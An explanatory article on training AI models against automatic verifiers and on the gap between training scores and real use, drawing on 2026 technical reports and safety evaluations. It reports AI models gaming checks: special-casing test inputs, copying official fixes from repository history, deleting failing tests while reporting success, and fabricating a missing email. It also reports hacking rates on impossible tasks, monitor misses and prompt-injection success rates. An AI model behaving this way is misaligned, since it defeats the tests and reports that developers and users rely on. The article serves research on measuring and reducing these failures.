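# Verifiable tasks, the gap between training and deployment, and reward hacking of the verifier

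## What a verifier is, and what separates training from deployment

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts each task many times. The checking program, called a verifier, decides which attempts succeeded, and training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a test suite that runs the model's code. For mathematics, it may be a script that compares the final answer with an answer key, or a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

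In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the method's name to Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and the method's popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores each answer with a second model trained on people's preferences. A verifier costs less to run and needs no human judges, and many researchers also assumed it would be hard to game.

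Developers care about what a model does once people use it, but training improves only what the verifier measures. The train–deployment gap is the difference between how well a model scores in training and how well it does in real use. Some of the gap comes from mistakes in the checking, including reward hacking, where a model earns reward by satisfying the verifier without doing what its designer intended. The rest comes from differences between the training tasks and the work that users bring. Researchers disagree about whether automatic checking narrows or widens the gap overall.

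### One bug fix, from request to reward

Much of the training on software engineering copies the format of SWE-bench, a set of tasks built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which released 500 of those tasks after software developers screened them, gives a simple example from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that `kernS`, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The code was reading a variable before setting it. SymPy's developers fixed the bug and added one line to the project's tests to check that `kernS` returns the right expression for exactly that input.

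The task consists of the bug report, the repository as it stood before the fix, and two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, such as the `kernS` test, fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both, and they check that everything else in SymPy that already worked still does. An attempt succeeds only if every test in both sets passes. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) defines its training tasks in the same way, as a description, a place to run code and a verifier with both kinds of test. This combination is called an environment. SWE-bench Verified was originally meant for evaluating finished models, but developers also train on it. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a system for running such training, draws on 122 production training runs that used it.

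Suppose a training run reaches the `kernS` task. The system starts, say, eight copies of the old repository, each in its own sandbox, a sealed container that keeps the model from doing harm outside it. In each copy, the model gets the same bug report and works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's published recipe for training a 106-billion-parameter model, provides a single tool that runs any shell command. With it the model can search for the function, reproduce the crash, edit the file and test the change. One attempt takes tens to hundreds of commands. The fail-to-pass tests are hidden tests, which the model can't access while it works, so it has to decide for itself what a correct fix must do.

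Grading starts when the model stops. The system in *Sandman* extracts the model's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the repository in a second sandbox, and runs the tests there. Chang and colleagues instead copy the tests into the original sandbox after the model has finished. Their reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks one unrelated function gets 0, the same as an empty patch.

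The update compares the eight attempts with each other. Under the most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failing ones about −0.58. Training shifts the model's parameters to make the text it wrote in the two passing attempts, including commands and reasoning, more likely and the text in the other six less likely. This signal is crude because a passing attempt may contain a hundred commands of which only three mattered, and the reward raises the probability of all of them. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tries to fix this by adding scores for the model's behavior during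 the attempt.

A group in which all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, provides no training signal, because every advantage is zero. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate that this happens in 43% of groups of eight if the model solves a task one time in ten, and in 66% if it solves the task one time in twenty. Chang and colleagues therefore remove tasks that the model always or never solves, which left them about 4,000 tasks. Mehta and colleagues keep hard tasks useful by giving partial credit. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks receives a reward of 0.25, but a single failed pass-to-pass test reduces the reward to zero.

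Large developers run this loop at a scale where people can't read the results, so they rely on tests instead of human judgment of the code. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training across about 120,000 coding environments, on a cluster that runs more than 10,000 containers at once.

### Wrong verdicts

A verifier can accept wrong work, which is a false positive, or reject correct work, which is a false negative.

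The `kernS` task allows false positives. A patch could fix nothing in general but add a special case that returns the expected expression when the input is exactly `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test and the old tests would pass, and the reward would be 1, but `kernS` would still crash on similar inputs. This would be reward hacking. NIST, the US government's standards institute, emphasizes the designer's intent in its guidance on cheating in evaluations. Under that guidance, cheating invalidates a result whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was taking a shortcut. Patches with ordinary bugs that the tests miss are also false positives. They aren't hacks, but they receive the same reward.

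OpenAI's example of a false negative is a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report was about a setting called `copy` that had no effect. The hidden test checked for a warning that the setting was now deprecated, in an exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a later discussion, so a sensible fix would fail. Cases like this remained in SWE-bench Verified after its screening. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of its tasks and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, where unfair rejections would be more common, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole set. Across the literature, Gupta and Joshi find that test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs, and that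 scripts for checking mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting right ones, for instance because the model wrote 0.5 and the key has 1/2.

### The gap as a sum of two terms

Let V be the verifier's verdict on an attempt, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. Let U be true success, 1 if the attempt really does the job and 0 if it does not. Write E_train for the average over attempts in training and E_deploy for the average over real use. The train–deployment gap is then E_train[V] − E_deploy[U], and adding and subtracting E_train[U] splits it in two:

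> E_train[V] − E_deploy[U] = (E_train[V] − E_train[U]) + (E_train[U] − E_deploy[U])

The first bracket is verifier error, which is the difference between the verifier's verdicts and the truth on the same attempts. The second is distribution shift, which is the effect of changing the tasks and settings while keeping the same standard of success.

Take 1,000 training attempts, of which the verifier accepts 700. Of those, 70 are wrong. Among the 300 it rejects, 20 are right.

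| | Truly right | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Rejected | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The training score is 70% and true success in training is 65%. If the model succeeds on 60% of users' requests, the gap is 10 points, 5 from verifier error and 5 from distribution shift.

The first term can mislead because it is a net figure: false positives minus false negatives, here 70 − 20 out of 1,000. With 70 of each, it would be zero even though 14% of the verifier's verdicts were wrong. It is safer to report the two error rates separately. In the table, the verifier accepts 20% of wrong attempts (70 of 350) and rejects about 3% of right ones (20 of 650). *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training with noisy verifiers, subtracts both rates from 1 to get a measure called J, which is about 0.77 here. Errors mostly slow learning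 when J is positive, but if J is zero or negative, more training stalls the model or makes it worse. For the same positive J, a high false-positive rate often does more damage than a high false-negative rate.

The first term is hard to measure because nobody observes U directly, so researchers usually substitute a stricter verifier. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines a "reward-correctness gap" this way, using the strict verifier as a working stand-in for the truth. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 short programming tasks, rewarding one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with a much larger set (about 105 per task). The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two models ended only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks. Zhang also audited all 2,821 cases in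 which the weak tests had rewarded a program that the larger set rejected, and found that only about half of the programs were actually wrong, so the larger set exposed real errors but overstated their number. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, which is very small by industrial standards, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that scale.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, has published figures that give a feel for the second term. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public benchmarks with tasks from its own engineers' working sessions. The median session task needed 181 changed lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The requests were also much vaguer, with a median of 390 characters against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public sets. A model that has practiced on long, exact bug reports meets something else at work. (The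 shift can also run the other way. If users bring easier tasks than the training set holds, the second term is negative and may hide a large first one.)

The split makes sense only if U means the same thing in both settings, and sometimes the developer has to decide what it means. Xiaomi found that the standard SWE-bench containers still held later versions of the code, so a model in training could look up the official fix in the project's history and submit it. The copied code works, so if U measures only whether the code works, the verifier made no error. The loss then appears as distribution shift, since a real user's repository doesn't contain the later versions. If U measures whether the model worked out the fix, every copied answer is a false positive. The total gap is the same under either definition, but a developer who picks the first will look for more realistic tasks when the easier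 remedy is to delete the history.

The same arithmetic applies to rates of bad behavior. Let U be 1 when a model does something harmful or dishonest, and V be 1 when an automatic monitor flags it. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of attempts in testing, the true rate there is 3%, and the rate in use is 4%. Testing has then understated the problem by 3 points, 2 from the monitor and 1 from the shift between testing and use. The dangerous error is now the false negative, where the monitor misses bad behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, makes a related split. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, counted misbehavior with an automatic grader and compared the counts with real use after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking they call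 calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and little from changes in what users were asking. Both sources belong to the second term, the shift. The comparison doesn't measure the first term, the grader's own error, because the same grader counted misbehavior before and after release and can miss the same kinds of cases both times.

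### Two claims about the two terms

On the optimistic view, distribution shift shrinks toward zero for coding and similar work, leaving a score that developers, including those who work on safety, can improve step by step. When a program can grade the work, a developer can make tens of thousands of training tasks from real repositories and bug reports, and can let the model practice with the tools it will have later. Cursor trains Composer 2 in the same harness that its customers use, with the stated aim of reducing the mismatch between training and use. The AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Jason Wei have each argued that models improve fastest where results are easy to check.

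The pessimistic claim is about verifier error and starts from the update rule. As Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO raises the probability of whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterward if the model has meanwhile found kinds of wrong answers that pass. In the worked example, the accepted share might climb from 70% to 85% while true success stays at 65% in training and 60% in use. The developer would see 15 points of progress, but the gap between the accepted share and true success in use would have grown from 10 points to 25. All of that increase would be verifier error, and perfectly realistic training tasks would remove only the 5 points that come from distribution shift.

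## The case that checkable work narrows the gap

In 2025, Karpathy and Wei each tried to explain why AI models improve much faster at some tasks than at others. Their arguments are about how easily a model learns. The claim that checkable work also narrows the gap between training and deployment builds on these arguments but needs further steps, each of which can fail separately.

### Practice and checking

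Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s, the best sign that computers would take over a job was that a programmer could spell out its steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. Training a neural network requires a goal but no list of steps, so Karpathy argues that the best sign is now whether an automatic process can check the result. On this view, progress depends on how far a model can "practice" the task. The environment has to be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts), and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). The `kernS` task, with its containers and tests, meets all three conditions. Karpathy expects slower progress on tasks that don't, where developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned elsewhere carry over.

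Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* starts from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparation can make checking easier. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but good test cases make it quick to check every later attempt.

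From this, Wei derives a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable it is. He names five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

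Wei requires verdicts to track quality, which means the verifier must have low error, and Karpathy's list doesn't include this requirement. Wei's law therefore doesn't cover a test suite that accepts a lot of bad code, and worrying about such test suites doesn't contradict him. Karpathy is stricter about automation. Wei counts a website like Instagram as easy to verify because any layperson can quickly see whether it works, but a layperson can't check every output in a training loop. Xiaomi had to build an automatic substitute for its web development tasks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a system that runs the generated page, records a video of it, and has a vision model score how the page looks and behaves.

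### From fast learning to a smaller gap

Wei's favorite example, Google's AlphaEvolve, has no gap between training and deployment. It generates and scores candidate solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Nobody needs that search to do well on a different problem afterward, so, in Wei's phrase, "train=test". Coding does have a gap, because users bring repositories and requests that the model has never seen. Optimists give four reasons to think this gap is small.

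A training container can hold a real software environment. All 120,000 of Xiaomi's coding tasks use one, 90,000 with a real request and 30,000 with a synthesized request. But Xiaomi's automatic setup produces a working container for only 70% of the repository snapshots it tries, across eight programming languages. The projects that drop out probably include many with unusual dependencies, which also have users.

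Automatic grading also makes it practical to train on a wider range of repositories, languages and requests, which should leave a smaller share of real requests outside what training covered.

Many users also run the same kind of check on the finished work. Simon Willison, in *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, a page of his programming blog, describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, the company's template engine. The agent ran about 120 experiments with 974 unit tests and a speed benchmark to check them, and the resulting code ran 53% faster. Lütke had in effect given the agent a training environment, complete with verifier. The job suited this unusually well, though, because the aim was to keep Liquid's behavior the same, and tests for existing behavior already existed. Someone who reports a bug or wants a new feature usually has only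 the pass-to-pass half of a training verifier. In the SymPy case, the fail-to-pass test arrived together with the fix. (And maintainers may reject code that passes every test.)

Finally, a coding model can check and correct its own work while people are using it. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check from problems that can be checked only with privileged information. A model can run the test cases included in a coding task in both training and deployment, but it has the answer key to a mathematics competition only in training. By this standard, hidden tests are also an answer key. A coding model can still learn in training to write its own tests, and then write and run them in deployment.

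### The comparison with robot simulators

Robots learn slowly in the real world and can break things, so developers often train them in simulators, which meet all three of Karpathy's conditions. But robots trained this way often disappoint in the real world. *SimEX* (2026), a paper on automated robotics research, explains that simulators can't exactly reproduce real perception, geometry and contact, so behavior that works in simulation may fail on a physical robot. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) calls overcoming this sim-to-real gap a continuing challenge.

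*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same framework for AI agents that use software tools. It defines the gap as the simulation score minus the real-world score on the same metric. If the metric is true success, this is the distribution-shift term from earlier, E_train[U] − E_deploy[U]. The paper traces the gap to four elements of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. These are what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how the world changes after each action (the transitions, or dynamics), and what earns reward.

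| Element | What can differ for a robot | What can differ for an agent with software tools |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy, delayed or partly blocked sensor readings | Typos, irrelevant text, requests in other languages |
| Action | Motors that respond late or imprecisely | Redundant tools, or tools with misleading names |
| Transition | Physical dynamics that the simulator gets wrong | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete data |
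| Reward | A simulated goal that leaves out part of the real one | Scores that ignore cost and delay |

Copying a repository into a container mostly reproduces the transitions, meaning how the environment changes in response to the model's actions. The model's commands run in a real shell and a real Python interpreter, so nobody has to model physical effects such as friction. Outside services are the exception because, as Liu and colleagues point out, simulated tool calls return clean results, while real services time out, limit how often an agent may call them, or return incomplete responses.

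Observations are harder to match between training and deployment. A container doesn't reproduce the short, vague requests that Cursor found in real work. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on tool calling in several languages. When the instructions were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight Chinese model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the tool accepted only English. A change of language alone raised error rates this much, even though the work is entirely digital and a program can check it.

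The available actions depend on the harness, which a developer can control. But the reward row mostly concerns verifier error, which a more realistic container doesn't reduce.

Robotics also has a standard remedy, domain randomization. Developers randomly vary the simulator's conditions during training so that the real world resembles one more variation. Liu and colleagues recommend doing the same for software agents, for example by injecting timeouts and decoy tools. Practice on thousands of different real repositories should have a similar effect without anyone having to invent the variations.

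### Carrying over to new tasks

Mehta and colleagues tested how well training on coding tasks carries over to different tasks and tools. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, for a single pass over 1,700 expert-written tasks, of which 1,000 were change requests in real repositories and 700 were command-line jobs. They evaluated the model on six outside benchmarks before and after this training. Four of the six came out after they had collected the training tasks, and they found no overlap between those tasks and the benchmarks.

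| Benchmark | What it contains | Tasks | Before | After | Gain (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Difficult bug reports and change requests | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | New features, often hundreds of lines | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line work | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 0.010 |
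| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of version 3 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | Whole systems, with up to 10 hours each | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | 0.089 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if training had no effect. Several individual results are statistically weak, and the largest gain, on SWE-Marathon, comes from solving five tasks instead of one. The pooled evidence is much stronger. Counting the two overlapping Terminal-Bench versions once, Mehta and colleagues estimate an average gain of 7.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 11.0. The improvement is also statistically significant on the newer benchmarks alone (p = 0.004).

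The evidence on unfamiliar harnesses is thinner. Four of the benchmarks ran in a harness much like the one used in training, so only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the 20 tasks of SWE-Marathon tested the model in a really different one. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score from before training came from an outside tester, and such comparisons can be off by several points. On DeepSWE, for example, the published score for the untrained model was 31.0%, but Mehta and colleagues got 26.5% when they ran the same model in the same harness.

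The model seems to have learned mostly to be thorough. Before training, its median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model built nearly everything but attached two functions to the wrong part of the program, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it acquired "a way of finishing work" and little new domain knowledge. However, they concentrated on tasks the model had newly learned to solve, so they were unlikely to find habits that had got worse.

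The study has two larger limits. All six benchmarks use automatic verifiers, so the results are about moving from one set of checkable tasks to another, which is only part of the way to real use. And a higher score on outside tasks doesn't by itself mean a narrower gap. If the score on training tasks rose by 30 points while DeepSWE rose by 12, the model would be more useful and the gap would be 18 points wider. (Mehta and colleagues also work at Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, so they have an interest in the result.)

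### The price of a change of harness

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured one component of the gap. They ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses that programmers use for real work. Before any further training, the model solved 64.0% of the tasks in OpenHands, 62.4% in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenCode. Only the harness changed, so a developer who tested this model in OpenHands and deployed it in OpenCode would see its score fall by 6.8 points on the same tasks. By comparison, switching to the next generation of the model added between 1.0 and 3.4 points.

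The obvious remedy is to train in the harness that customers use, as Cursor does. This is awkward with ready-made harnesses. The training update needs the exact text the model saw and wrote at every step, but a harness may shorten or rewrite the conversation as it grows, so the final transcript no longer matches. LEGO-RL records each exchange between the harness and the model as it happens, and leaves out any passage it can't match reliably.

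Training on 2,699 tasks raised the model's score by 6.4 points in OpenHands, 5.8 in Claude Code and 9.4 in OpenCode, when it was tested in the same harness it was trained in. The spread between harnesses shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8. Du and colleagues report the best score from each run, measured on the test benchmark, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

Du and colleagues also tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a coding model that another team had trained from Qwen3.6. It beat its starting model by 3.4 points in Claude Code, the harness its developers use for their reported results, and by 4.2 in OpenCode, but scored 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. They take this as a sign that a gain in one harness may not carry over to another. That may be right, but with 500 tasks a single run has a standard error of about two points, so the differences could be noise.

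Training can differ from deployment even when it uses a real harness. LEGO-RL restricts network access and hides the repository's history while the model works, because Du and colleagues had seen shortcuts that exposed grading information. Programmers normally have access to both. These defenses reduce verifier error but introduce some distribution shift.

### The supply of environments

Most methods for producing coding tasks depend on records such as bug reports, code changes or existing tests, which cover only some of what software does. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) starts from source code alone. An AI agent picks a feature in an existing project, deletes the code that implements it, and writes a description of what the feature should do. It then writes tests by running the original code and recording what happens. The tests must fail twice on the stripped project and pass four times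 on the original, in fresh containers.

More agents then search the container for leftovers of the deleted code that would let a model skip the work, and others review attempted solutions to see whether the tests graded them correctly. Ye and colleagues discard tasks with confirmed problems and keep only those that a strong model solves on some attempts and fails on others.

The final set has 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 languages. The median original solution changes 142 lines, which is much closer in size to Cursor's session tasks than to the fixes in SWE-bench. But the task descriptions spell out inputs, interfaces and expected behavior, so the tasks resemble real work more in size than in vagueness.

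Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 improved on all five outside benchmarks after training on these tasks. Ye and colleagues also held back 200 CodeMidas tasks for testing, so their study comes closer to measuring the gap itself. The score rose by 9.7 points on the held-back tasks (from 35.0% to 44.7%), 11.7 points on DeepSWE (from 10.0% to 21.7%) and 8.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (from 63.7% to 72.2%). If the model had mainly learned the quirks of CodeMidas tasks, the gain on the held-back tasks should have been much larger than the other two. Points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, but there is no sign that the gap widened.

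More training tasks helped only when the tasks were good. On DeepSWE, training on 1,000 filtered tasks gave a score of 17.6%, 3,000 gave 19.1%, and the full filtered set gave 21.7%. About 8,000 tasks taken before cleaning and filtering gave 17.1%, slightly less than the 1,000 filtered ones. Better verdicts may explain only part of this, because filtering also removed tasks that were too easy or too hard to learn from. In an unscreened pool that Du and colleagues examined, the screening model never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved another 13.4%, leaving few to learn from. Both studies suggest that raw tasks are plentiful but that finding usable ones takes a lot of computation.

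### Models that check their own work

All three studies found more or better self-checking after training. In LEGO-RL's OpenHands run, the share of attempts in which the model reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. Recovery from mistakes improved much less. Among attempts that included a failed command, the share that succeeded rose from 63.9% to 66.8%.

Ye and colleagues compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the model. Attempts in which the model wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than the others (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). The checks may have raised the pass rate, or attempts that were already going well may have left more room for checking.

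Mehta and colleagues give an example of how self-checking can go wrong. Models had to write a solver for a two-dimensional physics equation without a reference solution to compare against. The untrained model treated the problem as effectively one-dimensional, built a one-dimensional solver, and tested it on data that relied on the same assumption, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out the input that would produce it, and used the pair as a test, which exposed an instability in its program. A test that a model writes for itself is also a verifier, and it can accept wrong work when both rest on the same mistake.

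### Checkable and digital are different properties

Coding is checkable, and it is done entirely on computers. The optimistic argument draws on both properties, often without distinguishing between them.

| | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | Fixing a bug that tests cover | Grasping a cup, practiced in a simulator |
| **Hard to check** | Writing a biography | Finding a diet that improves people's health |

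The robot example shows that checkability isn't enough. A simulator can check instantly whether the gripper holds the cup and can repeat the exercise a million times. It meets Karpathy's conditions by replacing the real world with an imitation, and the gap comes from the difference between the two. Practice on a physical robot would remove that difference, but someone would have to put the cup back after every attempt, and the robot could make only a limited number of attempts a day. Wei attributes the digital world's faster progress to its speed of iteration.

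Biographies have the opposite problem. A model that writes them reads and produces text both in training and in use, so the setting need hardly change, but no program can check whether a biography is accurate. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* describes an AI-generated biography of the software developer Tim Bray with subtle errors that only Bray would notice. It is an open question how far skill at checkable work carries over to work like this. Wei's example of a diet of only bison and broccoli has both problems. Such a diet takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population.

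So coding environments are realistic mainly because the work is digital. Checkability makes an enormous amount of practice possible and lets the model test its work once deployed. Being digital is not quite enough, though, because a developer needs a setting that fits entirely in a container. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that synthetic environments often simplify the situations, actions and procedures of real work, and that agents that do well in them may still struggle outside. In Xiaomi's 50,000 tasks for general tool use, both the application and the request are synthetic.

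Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, describes an app he built with a coding agent. Customers logged in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payment service, and the agent matched payments to accounts by email address. People can use different addresses for the two, so some customers might never have received what they paid for. A program could check for this, since everything involved is digital. But a test with one invented customer who has one address would pass, and no training container holds data on Stripe's real customers.

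In the same talk, Karpathy offers a rival explanation for why models are strong at coding. He attributes AI's uneven abilities to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Code is worth a lot of money, so AI companies build more environments for it, and he thinks they have neglected many other checkable tasks because those are worth less. He compares this to chess. GPT-4 was much better at it than GPT-3.5, and he thinks this was because OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data. Part of coding's advantage may therefore come from investment, and similar investment could narrow the gap in other kinds of work.

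Neither Liu and colleagues nor the training studies above measure the gap for coding and another kind of work on the same scale. The evidence that the gap is smaller for checkable work is therefore indirect, mainly gains on outside benchmarks that are themselves checkable. A direct test would train the same model in the same way on, say, repository tasks, simulated customer service and a simulated robot. The same judges would then have to decide what counts as success in training and in real use, and compare how far the score falls between the two for each kind of work.

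## The case that checkable work makes safety easier to improve

Developers can score a coding agent on how it behaved as well as on whether it fixed the bug. The container that runs the tests also records the agent's actions, so a program can check whether the agent deleted files it had no reason to touch or reported success after a test had failed. Optimists argue that this turns parts of safety into ordinary engineering, in which people make a change, measure the result and keep the change if the score improves.

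The method is a loop. Someone sees a failure in real use and turns it into a repeatable test. The developer trains or adjusts the model, runs the test again, and checks whether the failure has also become rarer in real use.

### From an incident to a test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails two tests, and the agent deletes the tests and reports that everything passes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on that model's safety and capabilities, says researchers saw the model delete failing tests during training.

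Such cases are easy to find because the deletion leaves a trace, and a short script can search every session for removed tests. If the agent does this in one session in 10,000, the developer has to search about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A person would need 2,500 hours to check that many at five minutes each.

To build the test, the developer saves the user's request and the repository as it stood, and writes a check that the original tests still exist and now pass. If the failure had been bad relationship advice, the developer could save the conversation just as easily, but someone would have to judge every new reply, and two judges might disagree.

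The check can then serve as a reward in training, with 0 for any attempt that deletes a test, or as a score for comparing ten versions of the agent's instructions. Either way, the developer needs many attempts to tell an improvement from luck. If the agent deletes tests in 10% of attempts and a change halves that, the developer needs about 435 attempts before the change and 435 after for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Containers can run those attempts overnight. A person grading them at five minutes each would need more than 70 hours and have to start again for the next change.

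After the release, the developer can measure the failure in deployment the same way as before, by running on new sessions the same script that found the first case.

Automatic checks work only when behavior leaves a trace that a program can recognize. A script can't determine whether an agent should have asked before rewriting half the codebase, because that depends on what the user wanted. Developers often have a second model read the session and judge it, which is still much cheaper than human review, but the second model makes mistakes.

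### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full cycle of the loop. The company gave a limited number of staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. They saw unwanted actions that the existing safety tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. OpenAI reports that improving the model on these tests led to safer behavior in production.

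Optimists need this result, because a better test score matters little if nothing changes in use. But OpenAI gives no figures for the tests or for production, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. At the same time, OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, added a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it, and let users see and control more of what the model was doing. Some of the improvement may have come from these changes.

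Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. This tested the monitor more than the model's own tendencies. The replays were also inexact, because the model acts partly at random and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment perfectly. The company had seen no serious case since restoring access, but that period covers only several weeks of limited use.

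The account is better evidence for the loop than for the value of automatic checking. In a session that lasts many hours, actions that each look harmless can together lead to a bad outcome, so OpenAI needed a monitor that judges where a session is heading, which a test suite can't do. If the loop still worked, it can work with a fallible judge, though that takes more resources.

### Anthropic's tests in 2026

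Anthropic repeats many of its safety tests from one model to the next, so researchers can track scores over time. In one of these tests, researchers alter a task so that it has no honest solution, then count how often the model cheats instead of reporting the problem. For coding tasks, this avoids the usual difficulty of judging the solution, because an attempt that passes an impossible test must have cheated.

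A second version tests computer use, in which the model operates a graphical desktop. The user might ask it to forward an email that doesn't exist. The model should tell the user that the email doesn't exist. If it writes the missing email itself and forwards that, the attempt counts as a hack.

Anthropic shows the hacking rates in charts. *Reward Hacking*, a page of online notes on the Mythos Preview card, gives these values for them:

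| Hacking rate on impossible tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no extra instructions | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with instructions not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, with instructions not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Without extra instructions, the coding rate fell by only a sixth between the two models. With instructions not to hack, it fell by almost half. So the newer model improved mainly at heeding a warning, which helps only those users who think to give one. (The Opus 4.6 figures for computer use are odd, because the warning seems to have made hacking more common. That could be noise or a misread chart.)

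Mythos Preview hacked impossible coding tasks almost three times as often as impossible computer-use tasks, and the computer-use rate also fell faster, by 45% without a warning. This is the opposite of what we would expect if automatic checking made safety easier to improve. We can't tell from these rates whether heavy training against test suites teaches models to get past them or the coding tasks simply offer easier ways to cheat, because nobody matched the two sets of tasks for difficulty or temptation.

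Models resist prompt injection far better in coding than in the other areas tested. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will mistake them for the user's. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used a program from the security company Gray Swan that could refine each attack across 200 attempts. For web browsing, it used attacks that professionals had devised. The figures below are for models that reasoned at length before acting and had no extra safeguards.

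| Successful prompt injection | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: attack goals reached within 200 attempts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use: attack goals reached within 200 attempts | 42.9% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Browser: environments with a success in 10 attempts | 55.4% | 80.4% | 0.7% |

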